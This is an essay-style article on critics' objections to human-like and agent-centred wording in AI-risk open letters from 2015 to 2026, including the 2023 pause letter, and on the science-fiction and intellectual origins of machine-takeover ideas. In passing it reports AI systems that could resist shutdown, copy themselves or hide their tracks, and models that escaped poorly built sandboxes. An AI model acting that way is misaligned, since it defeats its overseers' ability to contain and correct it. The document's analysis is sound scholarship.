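# Criticism of Human-like and Agent-centred Language in Open Letters on AI Risk

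## The 2023 pause letter and the objection to its language

Since 2023 several organisations have published open letters warning that artificial intelligence could endanger humanity, and have invited scientists, executives and members of the public to sign. Critics have objected to what the letters ask for and to how they describe AI. They say the letters present AI systems as minds and as the ones who act, instead of naming the companies that build and sell them. The dispute began with a letter commonly called the pause letter.

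### The letter and its signers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter is less than two pages long and asks all AI laboratories for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model that OpenAI had just released.

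The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several non-profits. It says the other signers learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Elon Musk, whose name dominated the headlines, had no role in drafting the letter (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Musk's foundation was, however, a major donor to the institute.

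The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Mila, the Montreal research institute Yoshua Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Someone shared the text on social media before the agreed date, and people added false names to the list, which the Future of Life Institute then had to remove. Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March. The institute reported 27,565 on 5 May, and a later copy of its web page for the letter gives 31,810. The signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

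Two phrases drew most of the later criticism. Early in the letter, the institute described AI laboratories as locked in a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It then posed four questions for society, the third of which was whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The others concerned propaganda, the automation of jobs and losing control of civilisation.

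Signing the letter did not commit anyone to its language. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers in person. A large majority did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway, while others wanted to slow the companies down or alert regulators. This was a student paper without peer review, and its participants were self-selected, so the proportions are weak evidence about signers as a whole. Its figure of over 50,000 signatures also conflicts with the institute's counts. But the interviews are good evidence that some prominent signers endorsed the call for caution and not the letter's description of AI. The disputed phrases are the institute's, and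 it would be a mistake to treat them as the considered opinion of 30,000 people.

### The first replies

The earliest long reply was *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote AI Snake Oil, a newsletter on exaggerated claims about AI. Judging by a reader's comment under the post, it appeared on the day the letter was released. Narayanan and Kapoor took the letter's questions in turn and matched each with a harm they thought was already happening. They paired machine-made propaganda with people's habit of trusting automated answers too readily, the end of all jobs with a shift of power from workers to companies, and nonhuman minds with how easily users could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details. They wrote that science fiction "has primed us to think of terminators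 and killer robots".

They also accused the institute of criti-hype, which is criticism that reinforces a company's claims about its product's power by repeating them. In their view, a company benefits when its opponents portray it as the maker of "otherworldly tools". Techdirt reported that Narayanan called the four questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous" on Twitter. In the same thread, he agreed that the long-term concerns were valid but complained that people had used them strategically to divert attention from present harms.

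On 31 March the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They had written the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of very large language models, which the institute had cited in the letter's first footnote to support its opening sentence. Asked about such citations, Tegmark told Reuters that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

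DAIR (2023) contains the most compact version of the objection to the language. It argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what automated systems can do and anthropomorphises them (gives them human traits). This leads readers to believe that a sentient being stands behind the text on the screen. As a result, they trust the output of systems like ChatGPT uncritically, and the language "misattributes agency" by making the machine appear to have acted. DAIR (2023) concludes, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Each step in this argument, from wording to belief to blame, could be tested by showing the wording to readers. The statement supports the argument by citing an earlier paper by the same four people.

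The disagreement was narrower than its tone suggested. The four authors welcomed the letter's proposals on watermarking and agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. They added that academics funded by Silicon Valley should not make them either, and that the people AI systems already affect should have a say.

### Three charges

Much of what these critics wrote is about which harms deserve attention first. A reader could agree with all of it without objecting to the letter's vocabulary. The critics make three objections to the vocabulary itself.

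Critics say the Future of Life Institute borrowed its picture of minds that outsmart and replace us from science fiction, and that readers find it plausible because they have seen the films. They also say the letter overstated capabilities by describing systems as minds, or as "human-competitive", when they were nothing of the kind. Finally, they argue that the wording shifts responsibility from companies to machines. But wording could easily change whom people blame for a harm without changing who is responsible, in the sense of who ought to answer for it.

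Critics usually make these charges together, but they are independent of each other. A forecast that comes from a novel can still be correct. Readers might forget who built a powerful system even when it is described accurately, and might be angry with the company even when the system's power is exaggerated.

The signers answered that the words describe a real trajectory. In their FAQs, the institute's staff pointed out that many commercial laboratories openly aim to build systems that can compete with the best humans at almost any task, and that nobody knows an upper bound on what such systems could do. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, added that the letter does not claim GPT-4 will become autonomous, "which would be technically wrong", but that nobody can guarantee that no one will build dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future.

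This reply addresses the charge of overstatement, since it moves the claim from the present to the future. It is less helpful in defending "digital minds", which the institute applied to what laboratories were already building. The two sides hold much the same view on responsibility. In *The Pause Letter*, a piece for the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, complained that corporations still faced almost no legal liability when people misuse their AI systems to harm others. The charge must therefore be that the wording excuses the companies in readers' minds, not that the institute wished to excuse them.

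### Agents, instruments and minds

"Agency" in the DAIR statement covers several ideas that need separate names.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Describing or treating something that is not human as if it had human traits such as a mind, wishes or intentions | "The chatbot wanted to please her." |
| Agent wording | Sentences in which the AI system is the one that acts | "The model gave bad advice." |
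| Instrument wording | Sentences in which people or companies act and the AI system is what they use or make | "The bank gave bad advice through its model." |
| Functional sense of "agent" | A system that selects actions which tend to bring about some outcome, whether or not it has experiences or intentions like ours | A chess program picks moves that tend to win. |

Agent wording need not be anthropomorphic. "The program deleted the files" makes the program the actor, but implies no more about its inner life than "the storm took the roof off" implies about the storm's. Instrument wording can also be anthropomorphic, as in "the company built a digital mind", where the company is the actor. Separately, the industry uses "AI agent" for products built on a language model that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

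The functional sense matters because the institute had relied on something close to it before the letter. Struckman and Kupiec quote its 2022 account, in which the danger from AI arises "not from how it feels, but what it does" and concerns competence rather than malevolence or consciousness. On that account, a system can be dangerous without having a mind. The word "minds" therefore goes beyond what the institute's argument requires, and a sentence about systems that pursue outcomes nobody intended would have given the same warning.

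Bender attributes the appeal of human-like language largely to how people interpret what computers do. In testimony for the science committee of the US House of Representatives, she used the example of translation. People have to understand a text to translate it, so when we see a computer turn English into French, or into program code, we credit it with understanding too. If she is right, some anthropomorphism would persist even with the most careful wording, which makes it harder to say how much of it any letter caused.

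Writers also switch, without noticing, between describing AI as an agent and describing it as an instrument. Bengio signed a letter about minds that might replace us, but in defending it he wrote that the likely danger was what "humans with bad intentions", or humans unaware of the consequences, could do with these tools.

### The extinction statement

The argument started again two months later, on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre said it kept the *Statement on AI Risk* short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement would show how many experts shared that concern. The signers included Bengio again, his fellow Turing Award winner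 Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta.

The May 2023 statement on AI risk did not mention minds or outsmarting, as the March letter had, but critics still objected to its language because "extinction from AI" names a source of danger and leaves out the people involved. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that speaking of risks "from AI" is ambiguous but "implies an autonomous rogue agent". They asked about people who use AI systems negligently, recklessly or with malice, and argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage as a rogue AI much earlier. They did not deny that some future system might go rogue. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that AI "isn't a natural disaster, like a tsunami", and that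 those who issue the warning could stop building it. This complaint was stronger against the May statement than against the March letter, because several of the statement's signers ran the companies that were building AI. Goudarzi also quoted Bender, who said that "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their own practices.

The Center for AI Safety acknowledged the human role in AI risk in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day as the statement. The release specified that the danger lay in "advanced, future AI systems", and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use among the immediate risks. But the statement circulated without the press release. It could also have been phrased differently. In an opinion article for *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender urged research that would "keep the focus on not using this technology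 to hurt people", which presents people as the ones who use the technology and cause the harm.

### What could settle each charge

Historians of literature and ideas can settle the charge that the imagery comes from fiction. They would need dated texts and evidence of whether the scientists who worried about machine minds took the idea from novelists or reached it by argument. Proving that the idea came from fiction would not change how likely the forecast is.

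The signers defended the letter by pointing to the trajectory of AI capabilities, so judging whether it overstated them requires evidence of what AI systems have done, in tests and in ordinary use, both before and since March 2023. That evidence cannot settle the whole question, because the meanings of "mind" and "agent" have to be settled by philosophical argument rather than test scores.

The responsibility charge needs the widest range of evidence, because it connects the wording of a text to a judgement about a company. The letters' grammar shows who or what they describe as acting. Experiments can present readers with the same harm, worded with the AI as either agent or instrument, and measure whom they blame. Surveys and word counts of published text can show how common each wording is outside the laboratory. Statutes, court rulings and official inquiries are a different sort of evidence,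 because a judge may hold a company liable for its product regardless of how newspapers or the open letters described it.

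## Who acts in the letters' sentences

Readers can check the charge that the 2023 letter "misattributes agency" by noting, for each verb in its text, whether a person, a company or a machine performs the action.

### The four questions

"We" is the subject of the main clause in all four of the letter's questions, with the verbs "let", "automate", "develop" and "risk". Machines act only in embedded clauses, in the questions about propaganda and about minds.

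The Future of Life Institute asked whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". In that sentence, machines do the flooding and people only allow it. In March 2023, though, someone had to ask a chatbot for propaganda, and someone had to post it. The sentence also leaves out the government office or campaign that would order the flood. Mark Alfano, a philosopher who disliked the letter, treated the machine as a tool in a comment on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He wrote that GPT-like systems "can be used to generate" misinformation. The critics' objection fits the Institute's question well, because "Should we let people use machines to flood our information channels?" would have been more accurate and hardly longer.

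The institute asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". The question doesn't mention machines, and its wording comes close to describing AI purely as a tool that people use. Its weakness is the word "we", since employers would do the automating and many of the people it includes would be out of work.

In the question about minds, "we" develop "nonhuman minds" that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so people are the makers at the start of the sentence and the victims at the end. Most of these verbs can describe things that don't have human-like minds. Rabbits can outnumber people, and cars replaced carriages and made them obsolete. Only "outsmart" requires something like intelligence, so the human-like language comes from that verb and the noun "minds".

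The question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" also doesn't mention machines or specify who would lose or gain control. The noun "loss" lets a writer omit the subject that the verb "lose" would need. Many readers will assume that humanity loses control to machines. Alfano replied that the risk of losing control was "not to AI but to the ultra-wealthy", and he counted Musk and other signers among them. It is also possible that nobody gains control, as when a car skids on ice. The institute's earlier remark that not even the creators of these systems can reliably control them favours this last reading, but the question is compatible with all three.

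Immediately after the four questions, the institute wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", so "we" stands for a public that ought to decide. Josh Bernoff, an author and former technology analyst who critiques the language of corporate statements, asked in reply, "Who delegated them?" In *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*, Bernoff argued that tech leaders already make these decisions because no legislation prevents them. That was a fair description of 2023, when a handful of companies were already making the decisions that the letter assigned to "we".

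The pronoun "we" also refers to different groups as the letter goes on. It first means the signers who call on the labs to pause, then the society that must ask itself questions, then those who have "succeeded in creating powerful AI systems", and finally everyone who might enjoy the benefits. Readers can't tell from the pronoun which of these people built GPT-4.

### Where the companies appear

The critics' charge would be much stronger if the institute had left the developers out altogether. It did not. Counting the line under the title, the body of the letter refers to them nine times: "AI labs" five times, and "creators", "AI developers", "unelected tech leaders" and OpenAI once each. The word "company" never occurs. The most important passages are these:

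- **The race.** Labs are "locked in an out-of-control race to develop and deploy" the systems. The labs do the developing and deploying, but "locked in" also makes them sound like captives of the race.
- **The demands.** Labs should pause, labs and independent experts should write safety protocols together, and developers must work with policymakers.
- **OpenAI.** The only company named in the body appears as an authority. The institute quoted its remark that independent review might become important before future training runs, and added, "We agree."
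- **Liability.** The institute asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", a phrase that presupposes someone who must pay without identifying them, and gives AI as the cause.

The sentence that demands liability ends with the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause". This is the letter's most direct description of AI as an agent. The minds only "might" replace us, but AI "will" cause the disruptions, and no employer, advertiser or political campaign is named as a cause. The wording is oddly weakest here, since jobs and elections are among the harms that the institute's critics wanted people to take more seriously.

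Bernoff objected instead to passive verbs that leave out who should do what, as in the statements that AI "should be planned for and managed", that research "should be refocused", and that powerful systems "should be developed only once we are confident" about their effects. He rewrote the last of these with "developers" as the subject, then asked how anyone would restrain them. Such sentences omit the company without making a machine the subject in its place. Bernoff did, though, find the calls for labs to pause, and for labs and experts to write protocols, clear and active.

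The phrase "misattributes agency" is accurate for a few parts of the letter, mainly those about machines flooding information channels and the disruptions that AI will cause. More often, the human agent is vague or absent. The demands name developers as the ones who should act, as the critics wanted.

### Rewriting the "nonhuman minds" question

The critics' remedy can be tried on the sentence they disliked most. In instrument wording, "we develop" has to become something like "OpenAI, Google and their competitors build", and "nonhuman minds" becomes "AI systems". Each of the four verbs then needs a human subject too. "Replace" is easy, because employers replace workers with machines all the time, and they can also make a skill obsolete by buying a machine that has it. "Outnumber" is clumsier, since it has to mean that companies run more copies of a system than there are people. "Outsmart"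 becomes companies using the systems to outwit customers, rivals and regulators. The whole question would read:

> Should governments let OpenAI, Google and their competitors build so many AI systems, and such capable ones, that these companies and their customers could use them to outwit the rest of us, make our skills worthless and replace us?

The rewritten question names the parties that decide and separates companies from "the rest of us", so a reader can see who would gain. Somebody could also act on the answer, because a government can refuse permission, whereas it is unclear what "we" would do after deciding not to develop something that most of us were not developing.

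However, rewriting the question changes the outcome. In the institute's question, "us" included the engineers and executives. In the rewritten one, the companies benefit, because a tool that somebody uses to outwit other people is doing what its user wants. This leaves out the signers' main worry, that OpenAI's own staff might build a system they cannot control. Hanna and Bender's appeal to focus on "not using this technology to hurt people" has the same limit, because it covers harmful use but not a system that does something its users never asked for.

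But companies that compete with each other can produce an outcome that none of them intends, without any machine acting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk starting one alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does what is best for itself whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Companies can easily be the subject of a sentence about this, as in "OpenAI and Google may each build systems that neither would build if the other stopped." A system seems to need to be the subject of a verb only when it departs from what its makers wanted, because then no person chose what it did.

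A mixed sentence can cover that case as well:

> Should governments allow OpenAI, Google and their competitors to build AI systems that the companies may be unable to control and that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace people, including the companies' own staff?

In the reworded question, people are the subject of the main clause and the systems are the subject of the dependent clauses. It keeps all four of the institute's verbs and drops "minds". It is more than twice as long as the original, which is a drawback in a letter meant for quotation. A defender of the original could also object that naming two companies excuses any that enter the field later, though writing "AI companies" instead would fix that without adding length. The signers therefore needed a sentence in which the system does something, but they could have given their warning without using "we".

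### Open letters from 2015 to 2026

The pause letter was one of a series, and the others can be read in the same way. The institute's earlier letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called only for more research. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January 2015. The letter uses agent language in a functional sense, defining "intelligent agents" as "systems that perceive and act in some environment" and intelligence as roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences.

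The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, after the extinction statement of May 2023. Its one sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A separate note on the web page defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

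Two longer texts followed in 2026. On 4 March, the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), datelined New Orleans, 26–28 January. It has a preamble and more than thirty principles, and signers agree only with "the spirit" of these. In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) includes the full text in his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

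| Text | Who acts | What the machine does | Company or government named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, January 2015 | "We", the signers, who recommend research | Perceives and acts; "must do what we want" | None |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | "We", AI labs, governments | Floods information channels, outsmarts and replaces us, causes disruptions | OpenAI by name; governments in general |
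| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Nobody | Nothing; extinction comes "from" it | None |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | "We", who call for a prohibition | Nothing | None |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Companies, humanity, "an influential fringe" | Could resist shutdown, copy itself, curtail liberty, cause addiction | Companies in general; government in passing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Companies, countries, "we", the employees | Could help to create a better future; people may fail to control it | Companies in general; the US government by name |

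The subject of the extinction statement is "mitigating the risk", which leaves out who should do the mitigating. AI is not the subject of any verb. Lazar and his co-authors said that risk "from AI" implies an autonomous rogue agent, but "from" does not require an agent, since people speak of deaths from asbestos without supposing that asbestos acts. The grammar does support Goudarzi's complaint that the people building the technology are missing. The statement's two comparisons differ in this respect, because a pandemic can start without anyone deciding to start it, while governments wage nuclear wars.

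The 2025 statement also names no actors apart from "we". It does not specify who would prohibit superintelligence, develop it or lift the prohibition, and the signers want consensus that "it will be done safely" without saying by whom. Brevity only partly excuses this, because "we call on governments to prohibit companies from developing superintelligence" would still be a short clause. The context note on the same web page has "many leading AI companies" as its subject and gives building superintelligence as their stated goal, but readers miss this when the statement is quoted alone.

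Signers speaking for themselves were more direct about who acts. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Aguirre on the path "AI corporations" are taking towards AI "designed to replace people". The phrase implies that somebody designs AI to replace people, whereas the 2023 letter described minds that might replace us. A signer who had worked in AI for more than three decades wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence is "a strategic goal determined by a privileged few".

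By contrast, the preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens with companies that "race to develop and deploy AI systems". The companies are the subject of an active verb, whereas the 2023 letter described labs as "locked in" a race. Power goes to "unaccountable institutions and their machines", where the possessive shows that the machines belong to the institutions. But the principles switch between naming companies and naming AI as the actor, sometimes for the same harm. Under child protection, "companies" must not exploit children by creating emotional attachment, but a few lines later "AIs" should not cause addiction through "attachment formation". One principle forbids designing systems that can resist shutdown or improve themselves. It has the same structure as the mixed sentence above but leaves out the designer. In a supplementary statement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO,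 the American trade union federation, described AI only as an instrument and asked for a future in which "AI isn't used against us".

"Pacing the Frontier" has the least human-like wording of the texts that describe a danger in any detail. The signers feared that "capability development" would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control "the resulting systems". In this wording, a process speeds up, and the systems are things that people fail to control. Companies are the subject of two sentences, but in one they "believe" they may be close to automating AI research, and in the other each is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers work for these companies, and they presented their employers as worried and constrained without holding them responsible.

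Nate Soares criticised the letter for leaving out the role for machines that DAIR considers exaggerated. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In clause-by-clause remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi, he called the wording "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while signers meant future systems that hide their tracks, replicate and increase their own intelligence. In his paraphrase, the machines are the subject of nearly every verb. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but approved, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Fortune (2026) also called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague".

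### Whether the wording has changed

Of the six texts, only the 2023 letter calls AI systems minds. Both 2026 texts have sentences with companies as the subject, unlike the 2015 letter and the two one-sentence statements. Newer documents outside the table fit that pattern. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws warned, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's site, of a catastrophe resulting from the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems". Their wording presents the rush, rather than AI, as the cause. In October, 463 experts from 34 countries asked developers to keep AI models that are capable of hacking off the internet by default. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they wrote that organisations had disclosed security failures in which "their AI models bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments" (a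 sandbox is an isolated space for testing). The models are the subject of that clause, but "their" identifies them as the organisations' models, and "insufficiently" implies a failing by whoever built the sandbox.

This is weak evidence of a trend. The texts differ in length, purpose and authorship, and the 22-word extinction statement has less room to list culprits than a declaration with dozens of principles. The institute also still presents machines as actors. It advertises a study by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, with the line that the superintelligent agents "we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it". This line finally identifies who would gain control, and it uses "we" again. The safest conclusion is that "minds" has disappeared from the main texts and companies have become more visible, but there has been no steady move from agent to instrument wording.

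A letter's grammar is also a poor guide to what its signers believe. Bengio signed all six texts in the table except the employees' letter, and those five range from one in which nobody acts to one that begins with companies racing. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed the 2015 letter, the extinction statement and the declaration. It is unlikely that either man changed his view of who is responsible each time the wording changed.

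A parse also cannot show how readers interpret a sentence. People may read "should we develop" and immediately think of OpenAI, especially if they found the letter through a news story about OpenAI. They may read "companies race" and blame competition. The polling that the Future of Life Institute published with the declaration cannot show whether the grammatical subject affects readers. In it, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77% that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through emotional attachment, but these principles also differ in content, and only an experiment can separate the two effects.

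## Whether the imagery comes from science fiction

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "terminators and killer robots" to complain about priorities. They argue that films have made a remote danger vivid, and that these "sci-fi worries" take resources from more mundane ones.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who once worked for Google as an AI ethicist, told Nautilus that a century of science fiction has trained people to expect "a machine mind", whereas the systems that arrived are different in nature and structure. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argued that enthusiasts and alarmists share a mistaken ideology of "superhuman" AI, which treats people as slow machines for completing tasks. To her, "superhuman" means "human, but more so". Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as well as flies, whereas a cheetah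 does not qualify just because it can outrun us.

Vallor put this objection to Bengio at a conference in September 2023. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why silicon could not perform the same computations. Vallor shares his concern about unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure, and objects only that the arguments don't need the word "superhuman". Bengio defines it as outperforming humans on "a vast array of tasks", which is a claim about performance, and people who call a chess program superhuman rarely think it has feelings. The 2023 letter uses "nonhuman minds" instead. The word "nonhuman" addresses part of Vallor's objection, but she says science fiction taught us to expect "minds".

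### Butler's letter and Čapek's play

The best-known early claim that machines will succeed us comes from a newspaper letter, not a story. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper The Press in 1863, under the name "Cellarius". He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than plants or animals change. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which he said will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that in time we shall be the inferior race, because "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

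Butler thought machines would keep us alive to build, feed and repair them, and would treat us as kindly as we treat horses and dogs. He was at least half joking, since he also imagined "a fertile union between two steam engines" and ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. Selecting machines for usefulness should produce ones that serve us better, which doesn't explain why they would rule us. Butler's explanation was that we would depend on them. He wrote that every day more people spent their lives tending machines, and that if we could no longer give them up, our servitude had already begun. That is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's own worry about over-reliance on automated systems than to *The Terminator*.

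Butler's letter came before his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where it became the chapter "Book of the Machines", as Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The novel's society has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 300 years, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

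The imagery of revolt has a different origin. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on workshops with more than 150 experts, traces this plot back to *Frankenstein* and forward to *The Terminator*. Čapek gave no reason to expect real machines to revolt. His robots rebel as slaves have rebelled, so the plot works only if the machines have something like human grievances. If the letter's warning rested on such a plot, the critics would be right to call it anthropomorphic.

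Newspapers were already printing similar ideas as forecasts when Turing was designing computers. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) quotes reports that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products", or end up pushing buttons for an "aristocracy of super-minds". When engineers put a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer on public display, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Both "digital minds" and the comparison with nuclear war therefore have precedents in journalism about real machines.

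### Arguments that need no story

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) forecast that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. This is the best single piece of evidence for the critics' charge, because a founder of computer science was citing a novel for the idea of machine takeover. But Turing had already given his reasons. Machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would not have to start learning afresh in each generation, as people do. The weak point is his assumption that machines could think well enough to begin this process, which *Erewhon* does not support.

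Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a danger that doesn't depend on machines having wishes of their own. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a machine that learns to play war games. If the rules for victory we give it differ from what we want for our country, the machine may win on points at the cost of everything we care about, including national survival. Wiener also mentioned Butler, and he illustrated the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who makes a broom carry water and almost drowns. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that these passages overlap strongly with the site's own discussions of AI risk.

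The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument closest to the letter's "outsmart". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still, until an "intelligence explosion" left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it.

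Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", which acknowledged a debt of sorts to the genre. But he also discussed a story that counts against his argument, in which a machine refuses to design a better one. If machines did this, the intelligence explosion would stop.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought the argument had influenced the novels as well. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete impact of the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He also rejected the word "tool" for Good's machine, writing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

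Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and concluded that literature plays a part in their choice of career, research focus and ethical thinking. This pilot study was too small to show how common the effect is, and a researcher can choose a problem because of fiction and still answer it correctly. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, gave a more worrying example in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. A US Navy report had referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device.

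The closest precedent for the letter's wording is an article that Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published in the *Independent* in May 2014, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They hoped that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, but they also imagined it outsmarting financial markets and out-inventing human researchers. Since Tegmark's institute wrote the 2023 letter and consulted Russell, the letter's "outsmart" probably came from the institute's own circle rather than directly from a novel. The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because people who compare machines with humans readily use "out-" verbs, as Turing did with "outstrip".

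### Hopes and fears in 300 works

The fullest map of these stories is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. Cave and Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI lets us live much longer, but we lose our identity.
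- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI frees us from work, but we become redundant.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI fulfils our desires, but we stop needing each other.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI gives us power over others, but it turns against us.

Cave and Dihal argue that control determines whether each hope or its paired fear comes true. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explains that the hopes are unstable because a machine that could satisfy them would need humanlike qualities, which would also let it refuse. This is close to Vallor's claim that triumph and doom share one picture, but Dihal places the anthropomorphism in the hopes first and derives the fears from it.

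For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC then asked a representative sample of 1,078 members of the British public about all eight ideas. The table gives their results for the four fears, with the nearest wording in the 2023 letter.

| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely | Nearest wording in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% | "automate away all the jobs", "obsolete", "replace" |
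| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% | "outsmart", "loss of control" |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% | None |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% | None |

The letter therefore used the two fears that the public knew best. Its verbs fit obsolescence better, since machines can replace people without attacking them, and none of the four questions describes machines turning on us. "Outsmart" matches the uprising category only because the survey described uprising mildly, as computers becoming "more powerful than us". "Terminators and killer robots" is therefore a poor description of the letter, which never mentions robots. However, "replace us" goes beyond losing jobs and suggests one kind of being succeeding another, which was Butler's idea.

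Cave and Dihal's study cannot show the direction of influence, because its 300 works mix novels with non-fiction. Cave and colleagues acknowledged that their survey may have blurred obsolescence with alienation, because they meant obsolescence to concern jobs but also mentioned relationships and socialising when describing it.

### What an origin in fiction would prove

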